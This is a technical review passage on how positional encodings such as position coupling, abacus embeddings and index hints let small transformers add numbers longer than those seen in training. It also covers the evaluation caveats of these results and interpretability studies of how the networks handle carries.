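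The vectors near the limit get little training, however. With $k = 100$ and $n = 20$, an operand digit has ID 119 only when the count starts at 100 and the operand has all 20 digits. Since the training data contains every operand length equally often, this happens in one operand in 2,000. ID 50, in the middle of the range, occurs 210 times as often. McLeish and colleagues attribute the trouble at ID 214 to this imbalance and expect longer training to fix it. They limited each training run to 24 hours on one graphics processor.

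Position coupling sets the limit on length directly, through a maximum ID. Adding two $\ell$-digit numbers takes $\ell + 2$ different IDs: one for each column, one for the extra leading digit, and one shared by the plus and equals signs. In their main experiments, Cho and colleagues set the maximum to 202, so the numbers being added could have at most 200 digits. The random starting ID is always low enough for the whole sum to fit within the maximum, so longer training examples don't raise the limit the way they do with abacus embeddings.

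Index hints have the same kind of limit. McLeish and colleagues describe a list of 102 markers, which is enough for 101-digit operands and one extra digit in the answer. When they reproduced the method, they tried letting the first marker follow the last, because otherwise the markers near the end of the list occur less often in training, as the highest abacus IDs do.

Ruoss and colleagues had to make a similar choice about $L$, which must exceed the length of the longest test text. They found that a wide range of values works, but if $L$ were far too large, training would probably cover too few of the possible positions.

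Some encodings don't use a fixed list of learned vectors. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) draw positions as random continuous values instead of whole numbers, and report better performance at unseen lengths. Their method works with encodings that calculate a vector, rotation or bias from the position. It doesn't work directly with Abacus embeddings or position coupling in their usual form, because they have no vector for an ID such as 6.4. Cho and colleagues instead used their shared IDs as the positions in rotary encoding. To prepare the network for large rotations, they multiplied the angles in training by a random whole number from 1 to 5. Models trained on up to 40 digits then generalized much better than with ordinary rotary encoding, up to about 100 digits.

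### Giving equal relationships the same vector

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, label pairs of positions instead of single digits. In their scheme, every pair of positions $i$ and $j$ can have its own vector $p_{i,j}$, which the attention head adds to the key when it compares the two tokens:

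$$\text{score}(i,j) = q_i \cdot (k_j + p_{i,j})$$

Here $q_i$ is the query at position $i$ and $k_j$ is the key at position $j$. Two pairs of positions share a vector if they play the same role in the task. When adding numbers, two digits in the tens column are related in the same way as two digits in the hundreds column. Moving both positions by the same amount should therefore change nothing, so the vector needs to depend only on the distance $i - j$, which is called relative encoding.

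Relative encoding has trouble when the distance between matching digits changes with the length of the numbers. Sabbaghi and colleagues prevent this by writing every number in a frame of fixed width, with padding tokens on the left. The table shows the example in a frame of five columns, with a dot for each padding token:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
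| Input | · | · | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | · | · | · | 4 | 9 |
| Output | (ignored) | (ignored) | (ignored) | (ignored) | (ignored) | · | · | · | 7 | 0 | 2 |

The network has no causal mask and produces the whole answer at once, so each answer digit appears at the position of the second operand's digit in that column. The first operand's digit is always six places to the left. The distance would be the same in a five-digit sum, so the vector for that distance is trained on every column and works for all of them. With the same layout, absolute encoding fails once the numbers are one digit longer than in training, because the training examples had only padding in the next column.

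More varied training data was not enough to replace the special encoding when the researchers tried it. They added zeros to the right of both operands, which moves a sum into higher columns without making it harder. For example, 653 + 49 becomes 65300 + 4900. A network with absolute encoding got over 99.9% of these shifted sums right but did not generalize to numbers with ordinary digits in all those columns. On ten-digit sums, most of its errors were in the units digit. In the shifted training data, a nonzero digit in a high column always came with a zero in the units column, and the network had apparently learned this pattern too.

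The comparison helps explain why a random start works better than adding zeros. Position coupling shifts the IDs without changing the digits, so the model learns the vectors for high IDs from complete sums with ordinary digits. Adding zeros moves the digits but creates a pattern that longer sums don't have.

With the fixed frame, accuracy fell abruptly on 50-digit sums that filled the whole frame, leaving no padding between the plus sign and the second operand. Every training example had padding there, and the networks had come to depend on it.

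### What the network still has to learn

These schemes supply no arithmetic, so the network has to learn the sums of digits, when a carry occurs, and what to do with it. It also has to learn how to use the position IDs, whose vectors usually start as random numbers. The program gives the same ID to digits that belong together, but the network has no built-in rule for pairing them and has to learn to do so from examples.

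The details of the format leave different amounts of extra work:

| | Index hints | Abacus embeddings | Position coupling | Sabbaghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label for a new answer digit | The model writes it | The program counts up | The program counts down | Its place in the frame |
| Missing digits of a shorter operand | Zeros | Left out | Zeros | Padding tokens |
| Length of the answer | Fixed by padding | The model decides | Fixed by padding | The model decides where digits give way to padding |
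| Information about carries | Digits already written | Digits already written | Digits already written | The operands only |

With Abacus embeddings, the network still has to handle columns where only one number has a digit, such as the hundreds in 653 + 49, and decide whether the answer needs an extra digit. McLeish and colleagues tested alignment and length without arithmetic, using strings of 0s and 1s. One string is all 0s and the other contains a single 1. The model has to copy the 1 to the same position in an answer as long as the longer string. Given 001 and 00000, the answer is 00100. Abacus embeddings helped greatly, but the models did worse than on addition. Most wrong answers had one 0 too few or too many.

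Carries are harder for the networks of Sabbaghi and colleagues, which produce all the answer digits together and so can't read a carry from digits already written. In 653 + 49, the hundreds digit depends on a carry that starts in the units, and the network must follow it through the tens in a single pass. A longer carry chain requires information from more columns, although the distance between matching digits stays the same.

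Relative encoding uses the same position vectors for every column by design. Abacus embeddings and position coupling use different vectors for the step from ID 6 to ID 7 than for the step from ID 106 to ID 107, so training could in principle produce a network that handles one step correctly and the other incorrectly. Randomizing the starting ID makes this less likely because training then includes the same kinds of sums at both places, but the network still has to learn the common rule.

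## How far the schemes extend addition, and which ingredients matter

Before 2024, the best small transformers could add numbers about 1.5 times as long as those they had trained on, according to Zhou and colleagues. The best of these models used index hints. Three teams raised the factor during 2024, first to 2.5 and then to between 6 and 7. Their experiments also show which ingredients matter, although the factors are hard to compare because the teams trained, tested and scored their models differently.

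### Index hints with FIRE

Zhou and colleagues combined index hints, the reversed format, FIRE and randomized positions. They trained a six-layer network with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of sums right at 100 digits, 2.5 times the maximum training length.

They then changed the ingredients one at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
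| RoPE, NoPE or KerpleLog (another relative encoding) instead of FIRE | Even the best run declined visibly beyond 60 digits |
| No index hints | No encoding extended to longer sums, and FIRE and NoPE did poorly even at 40 digits |
| Ordinary digit order | Every encoding did worse, and FIRE declined beyond 60 digits |
| No randomized positions | FIRE did much worse, but KerpleLog did better |
| Random gaps between the digits | RoPE and KerpleLog improved slightly, but FIRE and NoPE got much worse |

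The last two rows show that the ingredients interact. Randomized positions helped one relative encoding and harmed another, so an ingredient's effect in one recipe is weak evidence of its effect in another.

The ten runs used the same training data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. After 10,000 training steps, every run had almost no error left on the training data and was perfect on sums of the trained lengths. On longer sums, however, the results ranged from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90 digits, according to McLeish and colleagues.

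In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the data. Changing only the order could change the outcome, although some starting weights did well with every order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell within a single run. Accuracy on the trained lengths stayed close to perfect throughout, so it was almost no help in predicting which networks would fail on longer sums.

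The researchers found no reliable fix. Stronger weight decay, which pushes the parameters towards zero during training, slightly improved the odds of success. A network with 268 million parameters varied about as much as the standard one, and one with only 5 million parameters beat it on 100-digit sums, scoring 80%.

### Abacus embeddings

McLeish and colleagues trained on shorter numbers, of up to 20 digits. Their training data was 20 million sums, with every pair of operand lengths equally common. The main network had 16 layers. They tested 100 sums for each pair of lengths and averaged the results of three runs. The tests included many sums of numbers with very different lengths, such as a 15-digit number plus an 80-digit one.

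An ordinary 16-layer transformer with abacus embeddings reached 92.9% exact match, averaged over sums whose longer operand had 21 to 100 digits. Input injection, which feeds the original question into every layer, could halve the errors. A looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, reached 99.1%. The "six times" figure, based on 120-digit sums, also came from looped models.

FIRE and NoPE did much worse with the same training data. Models that combined abacus embeddings with FIRE solved much longer sums than those using FIRE alone. Adding abacus embeddings to RoPE also improved on RoPE alone, which matters because most general-purpose language models already use RoPE.

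McLeish and colleagues also trained networks with index hints and randomized FIRE on the same 20-digit data. Their average results were similar to earlier ones, which had reached only about 25 digits from 20-digit training. They caution that a luckier starting point might have done better. Still, the comparison removes several differences between the two projects, because the training budget and averaging method were the same.

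Another set of tests used operands of equal length, from 101 to 159 digits. With the default settings, the trained position vectors only extend to 119 digits, so they cover 19 of those 59 lengths. A network that added perfectly up to 119 digits and failed on anything longer would average about 32% if all lengths counted equally. A low score on these tests could therefore come from a lack of trained position vectors, even if the network's addition rule were sound.

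Training on longer numbers improved accuracy beyond 100 digits, partly because it trained more position vectors. With the range of starting indices fixed, moving from 20-digit to 40-digit training numbers raises the longest length those vectors can cover from 119 digits to 139. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from learning a better rule.

McLeish and colleagues also found that every model did better for the same amount of computation when the training error counted only the answer digits and not the question. The operands are random, so a network can't learn to predict their digits, and training it to do so wastes computation.

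### Position coupling

Cho and colleagues got their main results from a network with one layer and four attention heads. They trained it on one million sums and repeated each experiment eight times, with two random draws of the data and four sets of starting weights. They counted a length as solved if the median exact-match accuracy across the eight runs was above 95%.

| Longest training operand | Position coupling (median of eight runs) | FIRE with index hints (best run) |
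|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 200 digits | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 200 digits | 100 digits |

The two 200-digit results are lower bounds, because the position IDs ran out there. The 100-digit result in the last column may also be a lower bound, because Zhou and colleagues tested no longer sums. Position coupling extended addition about sevenfold even with ten-digit training, whereas index hints gave no extension from ten digits and helped much only with longer training numbers.

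These results probably overstate accuracy on long sums, because Cho and colleagues kept the version of the network from each run that had the lowest error on 200-digit sums. They didn't train on sums of that length, but if accuracy on long sums rises and falls during training, as it did in the FIRE experiments, this method can select a version from a point when accuracy was temporarily high. A stricter test would choose the version using only sums of the trained lengths.

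In a larger experiment, a one-layer network with two heads performed well on 500-digit sums after training on sums of up to 160 digits. Training on up to 40 or 80 digits was not enough for that length. The longer sums were only 3.1 times the maximum training length, and Cho and colleagues call the performance strong without stating a threshold or the number of runs. The network had enough position IDs for 1,001-digit numbers, so a lack of position vectors can't explain why the shorter training failed. It possibly failed because digits 499 columns apart had never appeared together in training, and the network may have confused their position IDs.

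The team trained models on numbers of up to 30 digits and compared position coupling with three alternatives. Neither NoPE nor ordinary numbering with a random start generalized well. Index hints did better, but they didn't extend addition beyond 50 digits and failed completely from 70 digits on.

The comparison with index hints needs some care because Cho and colleagues wrote their own version, as the original code was unavailable. They also combined the hints with NoPE or random-start numbering instead of FIRE, which had given the best results with hints. However, the best FIRE runs had reached only 45 digits from the same training length, so FIRE alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

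Index hints also needed a deeper network than position coupling, for which one layer was enough. One-layer models with hints couldn't learn even their training data, perhaps because they had the extra work of connecting each digit to its marker.

### Why the scores can't be lined up

The three headline results answer different questions:

| | Zhou and colleagues | McLeish and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
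|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Index hints, with FIRE | Abacus embeddings | Position coupling |
| Layers | 6 | 16 | 1 |
| Training sums | 30 million | 20 million | 1 million |
| Longest training operand | 40 digits | 20 digits | 30 digits |
| Runs | Best of 10 | Mean of 3 | Median of 8 |
| Operand lengths in the test | Equal | All combinations | Equal |
| Result | Over 98% at 100 digits | 92.9% on average, up to 100 digits | Over 95% at 200 digits |

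The choice between a best score, a mean and a median matters most when some runs succeed and others fail completely. Suppose a team trains a network eight times, and each run scores either 99% or 0% on long sums:

| Successful runs | Mean | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 5 of 8 | 62% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 of 8 | 12% | 0% | 99% |

The best score shows that a network of this kind can solve the task, but it is weak evidence of how often training produces one. If each run has only a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten runs will succeed 89% of the time. A median above 95% shows that about half the runs or more do well, but three out of eight could still have failed completely. With a mean of three runs, a single complete failure limits the score to 67%.

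A curve of best scores can also mix results from different networks. The FIRE curve may do this because, according to Cho and colleagues, each point is the maximum score at that test length, taken separately. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) also credits each design with the best of five runs, but it requires a single trained network to reach the whole credited length.

Cho and colleagues also reported their own best scores to make the comparison fairer. By that measure, a six-layer model with position coupling, trained on up to 30 digits, was nearly perfect up to 200 digits. FIRE with index hints reached 45 digits with the same number of layers, training length and scoring method. The two projects still differed in network width, training data and the choice of which version to test, but the gap is too large for the scoring method to explain.

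No such comparison exists between these position coupling results and the 92.9% for abacus embeddings. The 92.9% is an average over thousands of combinations of lengths, many of them short, while the position coupling results give the longest equal-length sums that passed a threshold, so the figures don't show which scheme is better.

### Reversal and padding

The rest of the format still matters when digits share position labels. Cho and colleagues trained position-coupled networks with and without zero-padding, reversing only the answer, all the numbers, or none of them. The one-layer network generalized almost perfectly when the numbers were padded and either the answer or all the numbers were reversed. Padding helped somewhat even without reversal. When no number was reversed, accuracy fell slightly even on sums of the trained lengths, probably because a single layer has limited capacity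 to work out every carry before it writes the first digit.

Padding with zeros probably helps a one-layer network because it gives every column two digits to add. Without padding, an attention head that averages the digits in a column gets 6 both for 3 and 9, which sum to 12, and for a lone 6, so the network needs some other way to tell the two cases apart. With padding, the lone 6 becomes 6 and 0, which average to 3.

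Larger networks depended less on how the numbers were formatted. With position coupling, a network with six layers and eight heads did better than a one-layer network on numbers without padding or reversal. It did slightly worse on numbers with both, and Cho and colleagues suspect that it had found a shortcut. Abacus embeddings succeeded without padding in a network with 16 layers, which is consistent with larger networks needing padding less. Padding therefore seems to be more an aid for small networks than a requirement of shared labels. However, all three of the main recipes reverse at least the answer.

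### Addition in later work

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use addition to test other designs, and most of their scores measure something different. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) tested several new attention designs on sums of 33 to 48 digits, longer than those in training. With the answers reversed, the best model scored 87.2%, ahead of an ordinary transformer.

That score is teacher-forced accuracy, meaning the model receives the correct earlier digits of the answer before each prediction, so one mistake can't affect the next digit. If 87.2% is the share of digits it gets right, and the errors are independent, the model would get a whole 40-digit sum right only about 0.4% of the time. The score can't be compared with an exact-match accuracy of 95%.

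Shimizu and colleagues, who draw positions as random continuous values, give an example in which a model adds 50 to 60187731105. The model got ten of the eleven answer digits right with their method and eight with the baseline, so both answers were wrong. This is only one example, but it again shows that a model can get more digits right without any gain in exact match.

*Position as Probability* (2025) raises a more basic objection to hand-made landmarks. It describes a method that reaches 99% on 100-digit addition but depends on hand-crafted supervision and collapses when the pattern of landmarks changes. It proposes a model that keeps a probability for each place it might be in the text and learns how to update those probabilities. When the model writes out its addition in steps of five tokens, it has to learn to move to the next pair of digits after each step.

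### A failure with simplified labels

Shintani, whose tiny one-layer network trained only on two-digit sums and failed when the same sums appeared in a three-digit layout, also tried simplified versions of position coupling, abacus embeddings and the symmetry-based scheme. The figures are averages of five runs:

| Encoding | Exact match, two-digit layout | Exact match, three-digit layout | Accuracy per token, three-digit layout |
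|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary absolute | 92.0% | 0.08% | 20% |
| Absolute, with both layouts in training | 58.9% | 44.3% | 85% |
| Simplified position coupling | 79.9% | 0.00% | 33% |
| Simplified abacus embeddings | 42.9% | 0.02% | 13% |
| Simplified symmetry-based encoding | 74.8% | 0.00% | 36% |
| No positional encoding | 9.4% | 0.06% | 8% |

The last column is again teacher-forced. By that measure, the coupled and symmetry-based labels helped somewhat, but only training on the new layout made complete answers possible. Shintani concludes that, in this setting, a better positional encoding can't replace training on the layout.

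Shintani then addressed the failure in stages by adding training examples. The first stage trained the coupled network on both layouts, but its exact match on genuine three-digit sums was still below 1%. The network treated the hundreds digit of the answer as a sign that a carry had arrived. This was a reasonable rule for its training data, because two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so the hundreds digit was always 0 or 1. Adding examples that targeted this mistake raised exact match to between 2.5% and 4.5%, depending on the type of sum. Adding the same amount of duplicate data made almost no difference.

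After the carry mistake was repaired, the network often got the upper digits right and the lower digits wrong. Training on examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones brought exact match to 54% to 70%, compared with 31% to 42% for a control with the same amount of extra data. A two-layer network trained the same way reached 72% to 75%.

Most of the larger network's remaining errors were in the tens digit alone, which tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. A final repair aimed at this pattern raised exact match on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%, averaged over ten runs. All these later scores depend on extra training examples, and the data already included three-digit layouts, so the scores help diagnose the failure but don't measure length generalization.

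The simplified versions' relevance to the original schemes depends mainly on whether they used random starting IDs. Shintani doesn't mention random IDs and describes the encodings as inspired by the earlier methods, not as exact copies. If the IDs were fixed, the longer layout would have needed at least one position vector that two-digit sums never train. Because the answers were in ordinary digit order, that vector could have affected the first digit the network wrote.

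*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) shows that untrained position vectors can cause severe errors even in a task without arithmetic. A two-layer network was trained to reproduce the token three places back in texts of up to 16 tokens. With learned absolute positions, it stayed accurate at the trained positions but fell to chance at later ones. On 48-token texts, where only a third of the positions had trained vectors, its overall accuracy was 37%. With RoPE, it stayed at 100%.

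The carry mistake doesn't settle whether the IDs were fixed. Fixed IDs would also help explain it, since the hundreds label would have appeared only with a 0 or 1 in the training answers. Random starts would have broken that link, but the network could still have learned that the first digit after the equals sign is always 0 or 1, because every training sum had the same length.

Even with random starts, the experiment would still differ from the original ones. Cho and colleagues trained on many lengths at once, which prevents a network from relying on a single layout. They used vectors of 512 or more numbers instead of 16, and they reversed the answers in their main experiments. Shintani's coupled network got a fifth of its training sums wrong, and the abacus version got more than half wrong, so neither had fully learned two-digit addition before being tested on the new layout.

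The result shows that shared labels alone are not enough for a tiny network to add longer numbers if it was trained on only one length and writes the highest digit first. It is not evidence that the original methods fail. An experimenter could find out which missing ingredient matters by training the same network with reversed answers, several number lengths and random starting IDs, one at a time.

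## The addition rule a position-coupled model can represent and appears to learn

When a network trained on 30-digit numbers adds 200-digit numbers, the sums can contain carry chains several times longer than any in its training data. The network doesn't have to trace these chains if it writes the answer in reverse, because comparing a column's answer digit with its two operand digits shows whether that column carries into the next.

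### Five digits are enough

In every column, schoolbook addition makes $a_i + b_i + c_i$ equal to $s_i + 10\,c_{i+1}$. Rearranging this gives

$$a_i + b_i - s_i = 10\,c_{i+1} - c_i$$

Both carries are 0 or 1, so the left side has only four possible values:

| Carry in ($c_i$) | Carry out ($c_{i+1}$) | $a_i + b_i - s_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |

A carry leaves the column exactly when the difference is 9 or 10. The next answer digit is therefore

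$$s_{i+1} = (a_{i+1} + b_{i+1} + c_{i+1}) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i + b_i - s_i \ge 9 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit. The rule needs five digits: the two operand digits in the new column and all three digits in the column just completed. The units column is simpler because no carry comes in.

| Sum | New column | Check on the previous column | Carry | Total | Digit written |
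|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 653 + 049 | Units | None | 0 | 3 + 9 = 12 | 2 |
| | Tens | 3 + 9 − 2 = 10 | 1 | 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 | 0 |
| | Hundreds | 5 + 4 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 6 + 0 + 1 = 7 | 7 |
| | Extra digit | 6 + 0 − 7 = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9999 + 0001 | Units | None | 0 | 9 + 1 = 10 | 0 |
| | Tens | 9 + 1 − 0 = 10 | 1 | 9 + 0 + 1 = 10 | 0 |
| | Hundreds | 9 + 0 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 9 + 0 + 1 = 10 | 0 |
| | Thousands | 9 + 0 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 9 + 0 + 1 = 10 | 0 |
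| | Extra digit | 9 + 0 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

In 9999 + 1 the carry passes through the whole number, but the model never has to look back more than one column. From the tens upward, the operand digits in each column add up to 9 in both 9999 + 1 and 9999 + 0, but only the first sum carries. The model can tell whether a column carried from the answer digit already written there, which is 0 in the first sum and 9 in the second. It therefore doesn't have to work out the carry from the units upward.

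The rule has 20,000 possible inputs (200 for the completed column times 100 for the new one), and all of them occur in four-digit sums, so longer numbers add no new inputs.

This rule doesn't work in ordinary digit order, because a model that writes the hundreds digit before the tens digit has not yet written the tens digit it needs to check. The shared position IDs make the rule's five digits easy to find, because the completed column has the same ID as the latest answer digit and the new column has a neighbouring ID.

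### A network built by hand

Cho and colleagues prove that one layer and two attention heads are enough to carry out this rule with position coupling, zero-padding and reversed answers. Their Theorem 5.1 states that if each token's vector contains $d$ numbers, with $d$ at least 21, such a network can add operands of up to

$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$$

digits, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For $d = 33$ the exponent is 8 and the limit is 254 digits. For $d = 512$, the size of the one-layer networks in their main experiments, it is about $2 \times 10^{74}$ digits. The proof sets every parameter by hand. (A similar theorem, with two layers, covers multiplication by a two-digit number.)

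In the construction, 17 of the $d$ numbers hold the digit's value, a mark for the start token, a constant 1, and blank spaces for later results. The rest form two position codes, each a string of $P$ numbers that are either 1 or −1. One code stands for the token's own ID and the other for the ID one higher. A string of $P$ signs has $2^P$ patterns, so adding two numbers to the vector, one for each code, doubles the number of available IDs. The formula subtracts 2 because adding $\ell$-digit numbers takes $\ell + 2$ IDs.

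A head compares two codes by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. Identical codes score $P$, and different codes score at most $P - 2$. The construction multiplies the scores by a large number $M$, so almost all the attention goes to exact matches.

The first head compares the latest token's own code with the other tokens' codes for the next ID. The two codes match when the other token's ID is one lower, so the head finds the two operand digits of the new column. The second head compares the tokens' own codes and finds the three digits of the completed column, including the latest answer digit.

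Both heads also give an equal share of attention to the start marker, which has the value 0, so the first head averages three values, and multiplying by 3 gives the sum of the two new digits. The second averages four values, and multiplying by 4 gives $a_i + b_i + s_i$. This arithmetic relies on zero-padding to give every column two operand digits.

The feed-forward network subtracts twice the latest answer digit from the second head's result, leaving $a_i + b_i - s_i$. It then calculates

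$$x = (a_{i+1} + b_{i+1}) + \frac{a_i + b_i - s_i}{10} + 0.21$$

With a carry, the middle term is 0.9 or 1; without one, it is −0.1 or 0. The 0.21 keeps $x$ slightly above a whole number in all four cases, even with small errors in attention. Rounding $x$ down gives the total for the new column, and the last digit of that total is the next answer digit. The network performs this last step with 80 neurons, eight for each possible digit, and uses two more to recognize the end of the answer.

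The next table traces 653 + 49 with the same IDs as before:

| Latest token (ID) | First head | Second head | $a_i + b_i - s_i$ | $x$ | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| = (9) | 3 + 9 = 12 | 0 | 0 | 12.21 | 2 |
| 2 (8) | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 9 + 2 = 14 | 14 − 4 = 10 | 10.21 | 0 |
| 0 (7) | 6 + 0 = 6 | 5 + 4 + 0 = 9 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 7.11 | 7 |
| 7 (6) | 0 | 6 + 0 + 7 = 13 | 13 − 14 = −1 | 0.11 | 0 |
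| 0 (5) | 0 | 0 | Not needed | Not needed | End marker |

The equals sign shares its ID only with the plus sign. Neither has a digit value, so the second head's result is 0 and no carry is added to the units digit. The last answer digit shares its ID with no other token, so half of the second head's attention goes to the start marker, more than at any earlier step. This larger share causes the network to end the answer.

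Most single mistakes do little harm in this construction. If a written digit is one too high or too low, the difference usually stays close enough to its proper value for the next carry to be correct. Writing 0 for 9 or 9 for 0 is more serious because it can add or remove a carry, but the mistake spreads beyond the next digit only if the next column's operand digits sum to 9. Zhou and colleagues' networks with index hints mostly made single-digit errors on long sums. A rule like this one would produce that pattern, but other rules would too.

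The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. It also omits the normalization layers found in practical transformers. The need for sharp attention could be a greater obstacle in practice, because tokens that don't match still receive a little attention and longer sums have more of them. To keep the resulting error below 0.1, the proof sets $M$ to at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N + 3$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. That is about 5.3 for 30-digit sums and 6.2 for 200-digit sums. Someone building the network by hand can choose $M$ for the longest sum, but training on short sums only rewards attention that is sharp enough for those. A trained network could therefore have the right rule and a trained vector for every ID, but still confuse digits in very long sums.

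### Why one layer cannot add without positions

Cho and colleagues prove in Proposition 5.2 that a single layer with NoPE can't carry out the rule, however large it is, because it can't distinguish 12 + 34 from 21 + 34.

Each token's initial vector depends only on the token itself. Reordering the tokens therefore reorders their vectors and attention weights in the same way, so the weighted average at the equals sign stays the same. Every later operation uses only the vector at that last token, so the first answer digit is the same for both questions. The same argument applies to each later digit, so the whole answer is the same.

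Suppose the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4 make up two two-digit numbers. Their 24 possible arrangements have five different sums:

| Sum | 37 | 46 | 55 | 64 | 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of arrangements | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The network has to give the same answer to all 24, so the best it can do is always answer 55 and be right a third of the time. Cho and colleagues wrote a program that repeats this calculation for every collection of digits:

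| Digits in each operand | Highest possible exact match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 32.9% |
| 3 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 0.94% |
| 5 | 0.12% |

In their main text, they give the last two figures as 1% and 0.13%.

Reversing the answer or adding index hints doesn't raise these limits. With hints, the network receives all the markers and digits, but nothing in its input shows which marker is next to which digit. This helps explain why one-layer networks with hints couldn't learn even their training sums. But it can't be the full explanation, because some of those networks had ordinary position IDs.

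The proposition doesn't apply to networks with two or more layers, which can get information about order from the causal mask. It also doesn't show that position coupling is the only encoding that lets a one-layer network add. Cho and colleagues leave the requirements for other encodings to later work.

### Attention maps from a trained network

To see whether ordinary training leads to a similar solution, Cho and colleagues trained a one-layer, two-head network on 100,000 sums of up to five digits, then averaged its attention weights over 10,000 six-digit sums. As the network wrote the answer, one head attended to the two operand digits in the new column, and the other to the three digits in the column just completed. This is very close to the pattern in the hand-built network. They conclude that the trained network learned two separate parts of addition: adding two digits without a carry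 and predicting the carry.

The attention maps are evidence against at least one shortcut, in which the network works out each carry from the operand digits in the last few columns. This shortcut would succeed on short carry chains and fail on long ones. It would also spread attention over several lower columns, and the maps show no such spread, although they leave out weights below 1%.

But attention weights show only which tokens a head reads from, not how the network uses them. A head can attend to a digit and pass on very little about it. Even if the network uses all three digits, it may combine them differently from the hand-built version. For example, it could add the two operand digits and check the answer digit only if the total is 9. On correctly written sums, this gives the same carry as checking the difference.

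An experimenter could tell the two methods apart by changing a digit the network has already written. In 653 + 49, suppose the experimenter changes the units digit of the answer from 2 to 9. The difference becomes 3 + 9 − 9 = 3, which the hand-built network treats as no carry, so it writes 9 in the tens place. A network that first adds the operand digits gets 12, so it carries and writes 0. Both methods would be algorithms for addition, since they work for numbers of any length as long as the earlier digits are correct.

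The averaging could also hide exceptions. A carry passes through three or more columns that each add up to 9 in only about one in 700 random six-digit sums. That is about 14 cases in a sample of 10,000, too few to noticeably change the average even if the network handled them differently.

The mapped network is also different from those that added numbers of 200 digits or more. It trained on much shorter sums and had IDs for at most 15-digit numbers. But it had one layer, two heads and vectors of 512 numbers, like the network that did well on 500-digit sums. The maps make it plausible that the networks trained on longer sums use the same rule, but they aren't direct evidence of it.

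### Carry circuits in ordinary addition models

Researchers have examined carries more directly in networks with ordinary positional encodings. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a one-layer, three-head network that adds five-digit numbers and writes the highest digit first. It can't check a lower answer digit for a carry because it hasn't written one yet. Instead, for each digit in the middle of the answer, its heads read three neighbouring columns:

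| Head | Column it reads | Information it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Third | The digit's own column | Last digit of the column's sum |
| Second | One column lower | Whether the sum is 10 or more, exactly 9, or less |
| First | Two columns lower | Whether the sum is 10 or more |

Quirke and Barez replaced each head's output with its average value to see how the network performed without it. On problems that needed only the digit sum, the average training loss rose from 0.05 to 3.7 without the third head, but only to 0.08 without either of the others. They suggest that the feed-forward network then looks up the answer from 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, though they did not test this step experimentally.

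A three-column window is too narrow for long carry chains. In 445 + 555, the thousands digit depends on a carry from the units, which passes through two columns that each add up to 9. The window for the thousands digit stops at the tens, where 4 + 5 doesn't produce a carry by itself, so the rule gives 0 instead of 1. On random five-digit sums, such a rule would be wrong a little over 1% of the time. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports 99% accuracy for the network, which agrees well with this error rate.

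*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same three-column pattern in the attention maps of another one-layer network and also considered it too narrow for long carry chains. These networks appear to follow a heuristic, despite their high accuracy.

More layers and better training data can remove the failure at a fixed length. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 networks, most with two or three layers, to add, subtract or do both. The numbers had 5 to 15 digits, and the training data included extra problems with long chains of carries or borrows. Twenty-nine of the networks each made fewer than ten mistakes when tested on a million problems.

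One analysis of addition in these networks suggests a different way of handling carries. Each column either produces a carry, doesn't produce one, or has digits that add up to 9, in which case it carries only if the column to its right does. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens digits each add up to 9 and the units produce a carry, so all three columns carry. The network has to work this out before it writes the first digit, whereas a network that writes its answer in reverse can work out one column at a time.

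Quirke and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the networks. In four representative networks, swapping only the carry that determines an answer digit changed exactly that digit, while comparable control swaps did not. In a five-digit network, they left intact only the 48 of 152 components they had linked to the procedure and replaced the others with average values. The network kept 94% of its original accuracy, compared with none when they left random sets of 48 intact. With a harsher method of disabling the other components, the network kept 62% using the identified ones.

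Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a similar division of work in two-layer networks that add three-digit numbers and produce the whole answer at once. The first layer adds the digits in each column, attention in the second layer determines where carries are needed, and the last feed-forward network adds the carries.

Kruthoff tested the last step by switching off that final part in six trained networks. Columns that received no carry were still right at least 89% of the time on average, but those that received one were right at most 14% of the time, and virtually all their wrong digits were exactly one too low. With the most important attention head in the second layer switched off, the networks still added every needed carry, but in the tens and hundreds columns they also added one in about half the cases where none was due.

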